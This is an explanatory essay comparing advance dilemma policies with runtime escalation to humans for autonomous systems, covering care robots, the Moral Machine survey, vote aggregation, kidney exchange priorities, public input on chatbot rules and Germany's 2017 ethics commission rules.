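# Settling moral dilemmas in advance or escalating each case: how humans can decide for autonomous systems

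## What is the difference between settling a dilemma in advance and escalating it?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act for periods without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known kind; others bring medicine to care-home residents or search for survivors after a disaster. Engineers build them to fulfil several duties at once, such as keeping people safe and doing what the user asks. These duties are usually compatible but sometimes conflict. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Virginia Dignum (2017) lists some conflicts to expect: a medicine dispenser that holds too little for two patients, a rescue robot that has to prioritise one victim over another, and a health-care robot whose user wants something other than the best care.

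Humans can settle a dilemma in advance by giving the system a general instruction to follow wherever it applies, or they can have the system escalate each case to a person when it comes up. The choice is partly between rules and judgement, but escalation also requires some rules to be written in advance.

### What counts as a dilemma

A *dilemma* is a situation in which every option open to the system breaks some duty or harms someone. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, use nearly the same definition, in which the agent must choose among a few courses of action that each violate moral norms in a more than trivial way. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), describe a true dilemma as a conflict between two or more prima facie duties, which are duties that bind unless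 a weightier one overrides them. They discuss a case from the paper they are answering, in which a patient asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his autonomy is a reason to pour it, and the duty to prevent harm is a reason to refuse.

Some situations only look like dilemmas. Kasenberg and colleagues call a situation a quasi-dilemma when every course of action the agent knows of violates some requirement, but a better one may exist that it has not found. They imagine a military drone that spots a terrorist who will soon kill twelve people. A strike now would also hit four civilians. Firing and holding fire seem to be the only options, but the drone might be able to draw the man away from the civilians first. A system can be certain whether such an alternative exists only by finding one or by checking every possible plan, and checking every plan is generally not feasible.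 So a system will often not know whether it faces a real dilemma or has missed a better option.

### The two approaches

A *dilemma policy* is a general instruction, fixed before deployment, for what a system does in a class of dilemmas. In *advance resolution*, humans make such a policy before any case has arisen. The policy can be as short as one sentence. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a representative of Mercedes, told an interviewer at a Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first in a crash. After an outcry, according to Nyholm (2018) in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, von Hugo retracted the statement and said Mercedes had not made up its mind. If Mercedes had kept to the original statement, it would have covered every such crash of every self-driving car the company sold.

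A policy may be set by a parliament, an ethics commission, a manufacturer, a single user, or the public through a survey such as the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should hit. Nyholm describes a proposal by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues for an "ethical knob" that lets whoever is using the car set its priorities. This is also advance resolution, though an odd form of it, because the user turns the knob before any crash has come up.

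In *runtime escalation*, a system refers a single case, while it is operating, to a human who decides or advises. One form is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle without steering it. Every escalation needs a *trigger*, the condition under which the system refers a case, and a *fallback*, what the system does if no human answer arrives in time. A vehicle's fallback might be to stop in a safe place.

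### A care robot and a refused pill

The following example is invented, but similar ones appear in the literature. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a "Medication Dilemma" posed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a robot reminds a resident to take her medicine, detects that she has not taken it, and must decide what to do next.

Mrs Brandt is 82 and lives in a care home, where a robot brings her heart medicine at eight each morning. One day she refuses it. She is clear-headed, knows what the pill is for, and says she would rather nobody made a fuss. The robot has a duty to respect her refusal, which it breaches if it keeps pressing her, and a duty to protect her health, which it breaches if it drops the matter. Telling the staff could cause the fuss she wants to avoid. If she only dislikes taking pills on an empty stomach, the robot could satisfy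 both duties by offering to come back after breakfast, and this would be only a quasi-dilemma. In this example, the robot has made that offer and she still refuses.

Suppose first that a regulator of care homes has already set a rule for this class of cases. If a resident who is able to decide for herself refuses a medicine, the robot explains once what may happen without it, offers it again after half an hour, then accepts a second refusal and records it. The robot never hides medicine in food and does not keep reminding her. At 8:30 the robot makes its second offer, Mrs Brandt refuses again, and the robot logs her refusal. Nobody has to weigh her freedom against her heart at that hour, because a committee weighed freedom against health for every resident the rule covers, perhaps two years earlier. The committee also had to write the rule in terms that a robot can check, such as the number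 of refusals and whether the resident's file lists her as able to decide.

Another regulator might put health first for medicines that are dangerous to miss. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) offers a little evidence on what the people concerned would want. It reports the views of elder-care stakeholders, including residents and relatives, on a robot that reminds a resident of a therapy session she does not want to attend. All the groups put the resident's autonomy before care. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." But one participant put safety first when the worry was that staff would be unable to find a resident afterwards. Skipping a therapy session is also less serious than skipping a heart pill, so the finding supports a rule like the one above only by analogy.

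On the same morning without the rule, the home has set the robot to call the nurse on duty after a second refusal. At 8:30 Mrs Brandt refuses again, and the robot sends the nurse a message with the name and dose of the medicine, when Mrs Brandt last took it, what she said, and what the robot could do next. The robot has to do something while it waits, and here it leaves her in peace and keeps the pill at hand. At 8:41 the nurse reads the message between two other patients, sees in the chart that the dose went up last week, and speaks to Mrs Brandt over the robot's screen. The nurse learns that the new dose makes her dizzy, decides that Mrs Brandt can skip it this time, and asks the doctor to look at the prescription. The robot carries out the decision and records who made it.

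A busier nurse might have glanced at the message and told the robot to insist. If no nurse had answered by nine, the robot would have followed its fallback instructions to accept the refusal, log it and call again at noon. The nurse's decision applies only to Tuesday. If Mrs Brandt refuses on Wednesday, the robot calls again, and a different nurse may decide differently.

The simulated robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* also has a human supervisor, an offsite care worker who reviews its records several times a week. This supervision is probably worth having, but it is not escalation, because the robot has already acted by the time the worker reads the entry.

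### Who takes the decision: Dignum's list

Dignum asks who decides when an autonomous system meets a moral choice, and gives four possible answers.

- Human control: a person or a group decides. This covers a range, from an autopilot that a human supervises to a "guardian angel" that supervises the human.
- Regulation: the surroundings constrain the system so tightly that it never gets into a dilemma. Her example is the smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles.
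- Artificial moral agents: the machine itself evaluates the moral consequences of its options and explains its behaviour in moral terms.
- Chance: the system picks at random. The thought is that if choosing between two wrongs is itself a problem, one can decline to make a deliberate choice.

Runtime escalation is one form of human control. Watching an autopilot for the whole journey is another, but in escalation the human is busy with something else until the system calls. This makes it harder to meet Dignum's requirement that the person who decides has enough information when she has to intervene. A nurse interrupted while bandaging somebody's foot, for example, starts with no information about the case. Dignum also requires such systems to reason in real time, explain themselves, and show their internal state in a form the user understands.

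Advance resolution is harder to place. The regulator's rule for Mrs Brandt only fixes what the robot does when the dilemma arises, so calling it "regulation" is misleading. Regulation in Dignum's sense would keep the dilemma from arising, as the smart highway does. In a care home, that would be something like an implant that releases the drug by itself, so that there is no daily pill to refuse. Still, a dilemma policy shares two features with regulation as Dignum describes it. The moral reasoning can happen off-line, before the system runs, and institutions are accountable for the outcome. With human control, accountability passes to the user.

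At eight in the morning, though, the robot with a rule acts alone, much as an artificial moral agent would. In *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, Badea (2022) uses the term "implicit moral agent" for a system that does no moral reasoning of its own and gets its moral content from built-in rules of behaviour and from reasoning its human designers did earlier. A system under a dilemma policy fits this description, so it falls somewhere between regulation and the artificial moral agent on Dignum's list.

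A policy can leave a decision to chance. A regulator could order the dispenser to draw lots when two patients need the last dose. Dignum holds that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a system chooses at random. That seems too strong when humans have ordered the draw, because they can answer for that order.

### A driver's split second and a designer's months

A contrast drawn by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids in 2016, and described in Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), explains much of the appeal of settling dilemmas in advance. A human driver about to crash must decide both what should be done and what to do in a single snap judgement, and the law shows her some leniency because she had no time to consider. With a self-driving car, these decisions happen at different times. The designers decide what the car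 should do before the first one leaves the factory, with as much time as they want, and the car selects its manoeuvre in the moment. The designers therefore lack the driver's grounds for leniency. On Davnall's account, one could plausibly argue that releasing such cars without exhaustive debate is irresponsible, especially because one answer then governs every car of that design.

Settling a dilemma in advance also lets more people take part in the decision, whereas a driver in an emergency consults nobody. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports the view that the values in a car's algorithm should be a compromise among the relevant stakeholders. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* lists algorithm developers, system designers, ethics experts and legal experts among those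 who shape preset rules. The same article nonetheless expresses concern about such rules, which it describes as a "pre-adjudication" of the fate of people who may one day be in the crash.

Some researchers would have the program follow human reactions anyway. Sütfeld and colleagues studied how people respond to collisions in virtual reality, with the aim of modelling moral preferences on their choices. In a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling objects that it is unclear why snap judgements under pressure should be the starting point, when moral philosophy offers theories that people have thought about at length. The objection is hard to answer, because designers who have months to decide waste that time if they copy a reflex.

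How much of the designer's advantage an escalated decision keeps depends on the time available. Mrs Brandt's nurse had half an hour, which is much longer than a driver has but far too short for a commission to deliberate. Someone who gets the call in the last second before a crash is no better off than the driver, and worse off if she was not watching the road. Nyholm similarly argues that people in the car typically react too slowly for a handover to be a good idea in every accident, so someone has to program the car's responses beforehand.

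### What escalation needs beforehand

The example of the patient and the wine shows how much someone has to decide before a robot can ask for help. The Andersons suppose that the patient's doctor has told the robot to contact her if he drinks more than a certain amount in so many hours, because this would be a sign of depression or would interact dangerously with his medicines. The robot should then contact her and not pour the wine. The doctor has therefore decided in advance when the robot should ask for help and whom it should ask. She has also decided that it should pour no more wine until she answers, which gives the duty to prevent harm priority in the meantime.

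A fallback, then, is a small dilemma policy. If Mrs Brandt's robot gets no answer by nine, it accepts her refusal, which puts autonomy first. A home that had it keep reminding her would put health first. Whoever writes the fallback chooses between autonomy and health, a choice the home wanted to leave to the nurse. This hardly matters if nurses always reply within ten minutes, but if they reply only half the time, the fallback determines what the robot does in half the cases.

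Deciding when the system should call a human is also a moral choice. A robot that calls after the first refusal refers every refusal to the staff, while one that calls after the fifth has in effect accepted four. Quasi-dilemmas make the timing harder, because a system that calls at once hands over problems it could have solved, while one that searches too long leaves the human no time. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that an agent under time pressure will likely need a mechanism to cut off its search while it can still carry out the least immoral action it has found. A system that escalates needs an earlier cut-off, to leave time for the call and the answer. Someone also has to choose whom it calls, because a nurse, a doctor and Mrs Brandt's daughter know different things about her and have different obligations to her.

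A dilemma policy, by contrast, does not need escalation, and the regulator's rule had none. But a policy can prescribe escalation, since "after a second refusal, call the nurse" is itself a general instruction fixed before deployment. Arrangements differ in how much of the conflict humans settle beforehand and how much they leave to decide when a case arises.

### Four standards of comparison

Democratic legitimacy is the degree to which the people who must live with a decision, or their representatives, had a say in it and can hold someone accountable for it. Sensitivity to context is the degree to which a decision takes account of the morally relevant facts of the particular case. Foreseeability is the degree to which people can know beforehand which cases will arise. In an unforeseen case, one that the policy's writers did not have in mind, the policy may give a wrong answer. Timeliness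 is whether the decision reaches the system while the system can still act on it.

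## Can a public survey such as the Moral Machine settle a policy?

A survey is a cheap way to consult many people when settling moral dilemmas in advance. Researchers have asked people which road users a self-driving car should spare and which patient should get a kidney, and AI companies have asked how chatbots should behave. The answers are good evidence of what people accept, where they disagree and which facts they think should count. They are not a policy, partly because the results depend on how the researchers ask the questions, and partly because someone still has to turn the answers into an instruction.

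### How the Moral Machine works

The Moral Machine, a public survey described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), went online in June 2016. Each session presents thirteen accidents, and for each one the visitor sees pictures of two possible outcomes and clicks on the one she prefers. The brakes of a self-driving car have failed, and the car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which includes a girl, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

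The accidents vary in nine factors. Six describe the characters by species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether a group is in the car or on the road, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Each session contains two accidents built around each of the six personal factors and one that is entirely random. The program sets the situational factors at random each time. With about 26 million possible accidents, a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

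The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves. The site went viral, helped by a button that let users share a summary of their choices, and by December 2017 it had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. A conventional survey could hardly have reached so many people, but Awad and colleagues report that only 27% of the roughly 586,000 respondents who gave usable details about themselves were women. Most of the 586,000 had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

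The bias may matter less than it seems to. When the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the population in gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for one of the weakest. But reweighting cannot correct for every difference, and people who choose to play a game about fatal crashes may think differently from others of the same age and education.

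### What the averages mean

To measure how much each factor counted, Awad and colleagues computed its *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is

P(a group survives, given that it is young) − P(a group survives, given that it is elderly),

averaged over the other factors. Because the program varies those factors at random, young groups are no more likely than elderly ones to be crossing legally or sitting in the car, and the difference can be put down to age. Zero would mean that age made no difference on average, and 1 would mean that the young always survived.

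The effect for age is 0.49. When a young group faces an elderly one, exactly one of them survives, so the two survival probabilities add up to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means that the young survived in about three out of four accidents. This could happen if nearly everyone leans towards the young but lets something else override that preference a quarter of the time, or if three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the elderly. A legislator would want to know which is true, but she can't work it out from the average. The average also doesn't directly show whom people would spare in a particular crash, such as one that pits one child against three pensioners.

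Awad and colleagues plot the other eight effects without printing their values, but the order is clear. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Next came sparing people who cross legally and people of higher status, followed by fit characters, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course. In the manuscript version, they write that the last two preferences seem too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates.

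They also computed the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters came out:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains, among others, Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

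The preferences for sparing young people and high-status people were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also strongly favoured women and fit people, but they favoured humans over pets less than others did. The moderate preference for law-abiding pedestrians and the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers were about the same in every cluster.

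A carmaker that sells in all three regions therefore cannot use one set of weights to match public preferences in each. It is also not obvious that a government should copy its own country's average. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status, so a car that followed the local average would favour executives over homeless people most strongly in the most unequal countries. Awad and colleagues say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They argue for collecting the data because people will not buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the rules repugnant.

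The accidents are also simpler than real ones. In the game, it is certain who is a child and who will die. A real car might detect only a blurred shape, and could only estimate the person's age and the probability of killing them at a given speed. Respondents never said how likely one death has to be before it outweighs another.

### When respondents could ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine has no option for saying that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this missing option produced much of the apparent wish for unequal treatment. They directly asked 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples that roughly matched their countries' populations, how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to pick a side, for instance to kill men and save women or the reverse.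 The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When respondents had two options, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many lives or few.

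Because the phrase "treat equally" may have appealed to people in itself, Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car would have to act, while the other also used personal features such as age and gender. Most respondents (89.9%) preferred the first car.

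In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. One could describe the third option as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which few would find attractive. They noted that the second study's more neutral wording had cut support for equality by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions. They also argued that a Moral Machine visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it herself and decided by the other factors. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

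The team also had unpublished data from a page that users could open after judging their thirteen accidents. It had one slider for each factor, which users could set anywhere between, say, a baby and an elderly person. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and no loaded words described it. The 585,531 users who moved at least one slider confirmed the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. The most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the midpoint for social status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters when they judged the accidents. The team took this difference as a sign of a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

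The slider data are not neutral either, because the program estimated each slider's starting position from the user's earlier choices, all of which were forced. The pattern held among users who moved the relevant slider, which reduces this concern, but they may have stopped too close to the starting position.

The studies agree on more than the exchange suggests. Researchers found no public preference for weighing gender, fitness or status with any method that let people ask for equality. Most people want the car to save more lives, whichever way researchers ask. The studies disagree about age, which strongly affected people's answers in the accident scenarios and sliders, although four fifths of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to ignore it. The data do not show which of these is the public's real view. Many people may have no settled view until someone asks, a possibility the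 Moral Machine team also considers. If so, whoever commissions the survey can influence the answer by choosing its format.

"Treat everyone equally" is also an incomplete instruction. It specifies what the car should ignore, but a car that must hit one of two people still needs a way to choose, such as staying on course or picking at random.

### A decision rule from 1.3 million voters

The survey results so far are averages, but a car needs a rule that gives an answer in each case. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a rule from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. They intend it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what to do. Their method has four steps.

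1. Collect answers. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 features describes each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the twenty character types, and how many there are in all.
2. Learn a model of each voter. The model gives the voter a weight for every feature. The score of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the voter tends to choose the outcome with the higher score. If β stands for the voter's weights and x and z for two outcomes, the probability that she chooses x is Φ(β·x − β·z). The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.84 when x is ahead by one point. The program looks for the weights that make her actual answers most probable.
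3. Average the models. The researchers add up all the voters' weights, feature by feature, and divide by the number of voters.
4. Choose in the new case. The car computes the score of each available outcome with the averaged weights and takes the highest.

The last step simply picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within this kind of model, this outcome also wins, or at least ties for first place, under a wide range of voting rules. These include plurality, where the outcome ranked first by the most voters wins, and the Borda count, where voters give more points to outcomes they rank higher. The designers therefore do not have to settle which voting rule is best. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the same four steps, defines a further efficiency property, and shows that many rules also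 satisfy it.

The averaging in the third step matters more, because it gives extra influence to voters with very strong preferences. Suppose three voters compare options by two features, the number of people spared and the number of children among them. Option X spares three adults, and option Y spares one adult and one child. Two voters care only about the number of people spared, so they give the features weights of 1 and 0 and score X at 3 and Y at 2. The third cares greatly about children, gives weights of 1 and 6, and scores X at 3 and Y at 8. The averaged weights are 1 and 2, which put Y ahead by 4 to 3, although two of the three voters prefer X. By the formula above, each of the first two would vote for X with a probability of 0.84 and the third almost never would, so X's expected share of the vote is 56%.

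This seems to happen rarely with real data. In 3,000 test cases, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with the result of a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure how well the average stands in for the individual models. The researchers could not check how well those models represent the voters, since nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted on a new case.

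The individual models may be unreliable because the program had to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 answers per voter. In a simulation with ten features and known true weights, the program found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in the individual models to cancel out over so many voters. They also cite later work that improves the models by pooling information across voters.

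In the terms of the previous section, the system is advance resolution, although Noothigattu and colleagues describe it as aggregating preferences "at runtime". The voters gave their answers long before the crash, about other accidents, and no human hears of this one in time to decide anything. The dilemma policy consists of 23 averaged numbers. Unlike a written rule such as the one for Mrs Brandt's medicine, it gives an answer in every case that the 23 features can describe, including combinations nobody considered. But a fact outside the list cannot influence the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the list omits probabilities and degrees of harm, and that it includes gender and profession, which perhaps should not decide who lives.

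A smaller electorate can do better on some of these points. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on donated food. The decisions were about where to take the food, and the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. They knew the work and had more of a stake in the result than visitors to a website. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the models then predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

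### Asking first which facts should count

The Moral Machine's designers chose its nine factors themselves. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked people which factors should count. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Most exchanges also give certain patients priority weights, which a committee sets, often by an opaque process.

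The researchers asked 100 people to name four facts about a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common fact on the first list, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Having dependents was far behind (18 to 5). Most respondents did not find race an acceptable factor. The researchers kept the top three facts and gave each two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

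Another 289 people then compared every pair of these eight kinds of patient. They chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0% of the comparisons where she appeared, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer in 6.4%. The researchers used these choices to compute a score for each kind of patient. The probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The top patient has a score of 1, the second 0.24 and the last 0.003.

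These scores do not measure the value of lives, and Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the method on this point. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose between sets of swaps that reach this number. They limited the scores to this role because they had never asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, so the answers could not justify such a trade. They also tried a second set of scores that kept the order of the patients but made the gaps tiny and equal, and the results hardly changed. The criticism therefore matters little in practice when the scores only break ties, but it would matter much more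 if the algorithm could use them to give up two transplants for one.

The tie-breaking still had large effects on some patients. The researchers ran twenty simulations of five years of matching. About 62% of all patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. Without the scores, every kind of patient had about the same chance, but with them the most favoured kind found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference occurred among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, for example because the patient has type O. The respondents had not been told about blood types and could hardly have foreseen this, so a policymaker who saw only the survey would not have known whom the priorities would hurt.

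Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real kidney exchange. That would require the participation of patients, donors and surgeons, expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and more than two values for age. They regard the study as proof that the method is technically feasible.

### Do people repeat their own answers?

Surveys of this kind usually ask each person a question only once. If they would have answered differently on another day, their answer is less stable than a moral view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between two kidney patients. Thirty people took part in the first study, and 82 in a second with more complicated patient profiles. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices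 appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

Three of the six cases were easy, and nearly everyone agreed on them, but the other three divided the participants. The researchers measured stability as how often a participant gave her more frequent answer, so it can range from 50% to 100%. In the second study, stability was at least 99.0% for each easy case and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the divisive ones. Across both studies, participants departed from their usual answer in a divisive case about 10 to 18% of the time, with large differences between people.

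Carelessness probably does not explain much of this instability. The researchers threw out sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. In the second study, participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers tended to be less stable when people took longer to respond and, more clearly, when they found the choice difficult.

This need not overturn the result of a large survey. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether the group's overall verdict changed. If people change their answers independently of each other, most of the changes cancel out, as Noothigattu and colleagues hope. They would not cancel out if everyone shifted in the same direction, say after a week of news about a child killed by a driverless car. The manuscript of the Moral Machine paper raises a similar possibility, that preferences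 may change once such cars begin to kill identifiable people.

Unfortunately for designers, survey answers are less stable on divisive questions. They are firm on questions where everyone agrees, but a committee could have guessed most of those answers. In one divisive choice, participants split 52.9% to 47.1%, and the average participant contradicted their usual answer about one time in seven. A policy based on a split like this should probably record how close it was.

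### Public input on language models

Companies that make language models, the programs behind chatbots, also write general instructions for difficult requests, and some have asked the public about them. In 2023, the company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an early exercise of this kind, called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a written set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the instructions for its Claude models.

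OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes instructions for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In a February 2025 update to the document, it mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of models and proposed rules. In a larger effort that August, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). It found that they largely agreed with the document, which it changed in response to some of the disagreements. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the company turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the data for other researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as still evolving and says the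 company is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

Both exercises changed a real document, which the Moral Machine did not do by itself. But a thousand people are few for a product with users all over the world, and in both cases the company decided what to do with the answers. Participants in the Anthropic exercise could raise new concerns. A company that instead compares people's views with a text it has already written learns where they object, but it may miss subjects covered by neither the text nor the questions. Broad agreement is also less informative if most of the questions were easy, as the kidney study suggests. OpenAI was therefore sensible to look at the disagreements, because that is where a company can learn something new from a survey.

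### From answers to an instruction

Suppose the regulator of Mrs Brandt's care home wants to survey residents, relatives and nurses before writing a rule on refused medicines. The regulator could start with open questions, as Freedman and colleagues did, to learn which facts people think should count, perhaps the danger of missing a dose or whether the resident seems confused. The survey might show that nearly everyone rejects hiding pills in food, and that relatives and nurses disagree about how often the robot should remind a resident. Repeating the questions two weeks later would show which of these views are firm. The survey should also let people answer that a factor should not count at all, and try more than one wording.

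She would then still have to turn the answers into a rule. She has to decide whether residents' answers count for more than relatives', because in a plain average each group's weight depends on how many of its members happen to reply. She may also want to exclude some factors however popular they are, as a German ethics commission did in 2017 when it rejected distinctions by age and other personal features in unavoidable crashes. She has to define "seems confused" in terms the robot can detect and tell it what to do when it is unsure. Testing the draft rule on past refusals would show whom it affects. In the kidney exchange, those affected turned out to be people with particular blood types. Because views may change once the robot is in use, she also needs to set a date for asking again.

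Each of these steps involves a moral decision that the respondents did not make. The regulator can use their answers to defend her choices, and she will struggle to defend a rule that most of them reject. Whether their support for a rule would give her the authority to impose it is a separate question.

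## What have ethics commissions and legislatures settled, and what have they left open?

Unlike a survey of what people would accept, a law can bind carmakers. Germany's parliament was the first legislature to try a comprehensive law on self-driving cars. An ethics commission wrote rules in 2017, parliament turned some of them into a statute in 2021, and the transport ministry added a decree in 2022. German law now requires a self-driving car to put human life before property, and forbids it to choose between people by age or gender or to favour its own occupants. It does not settle whether the car may hit one person to spare five.

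### The German Ethics Commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's transport minister, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in July 2016, according to commission member Luetge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and published its report in June 2017. It held five plenary meetings in Berlin, heard outside experts, and took test drives in automated cars from several manufacturers. Five working groups prepared the material, including one on unavoidable harm chaired by Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law.

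The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists fourteen members, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included academics in law, ethics and technology, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal public prosecutor, the head of the federation of consumer organisations, the president of Germany's largest motoring club, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and a board member of Daimler, which made Mercedes cars. The outcry over von Hugo's promise to put Mercedes owners first came within weeks of the commission's first meeting. No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists, although some of the rules are about them.

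The commission agreed on twenty rules, four of which bear directly on dilemmas:

- Rule 2: Protecting people comes before all other considerations of usefulness. Automated cars should get a licence only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers.
- Rule 7: When harm is unavoidable, human life has top priority. As far as the technology allows, a car has to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.
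- Rule 8: A genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, depends on the actual situation. Nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9: In an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Offsetting victims against one another is also prohibited. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

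The commission had doubts even about Rule 7, because damage to property may also harm people, for example if a road tanker spills its oil or a power line that supplies a whole city is damaged. The members kept the rule because existing technology can follow it and because they expected it to prevent the most harm in most cases.

Rule 9's instructions for dilemmas are consistent with Rule 8, which states that no one can program the answer to a dilemma. The instructions only exclude some reasons for a choice and, like the survey answer "treat everyone equally", leave the choice itself open.

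### Where the members could not agree

Rule 9 prohibits offsetting lives but, in the next sentence, allows programs that reduce the number of injuries. The commission's explanation leaves this tension unresolved. The commission starts from a 2006 constitutional ruling against shooting down hijacked airliners and concludes that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others. It then argues that programming a car is different because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. If a program that minimises the number of victims lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is beforehand in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. On this argument, such a program could be compatible with the inviolability of human dignity under Article 1(1) of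 Germany's constitution, the Basic Law.

The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It calls the individual "sacrosanct" and holds that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if this is the only way to save them. But it suggests an exception when several lives are already in imminent danger. In those cases, it says, it seems reasonable to demand the action that leads to the fewest deaths. The members admit that they did not resolve the question satisfactorily or agree on every point, and they recommend further study. The legal scholar Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds the whole passage confused, and that criticism seems fair.

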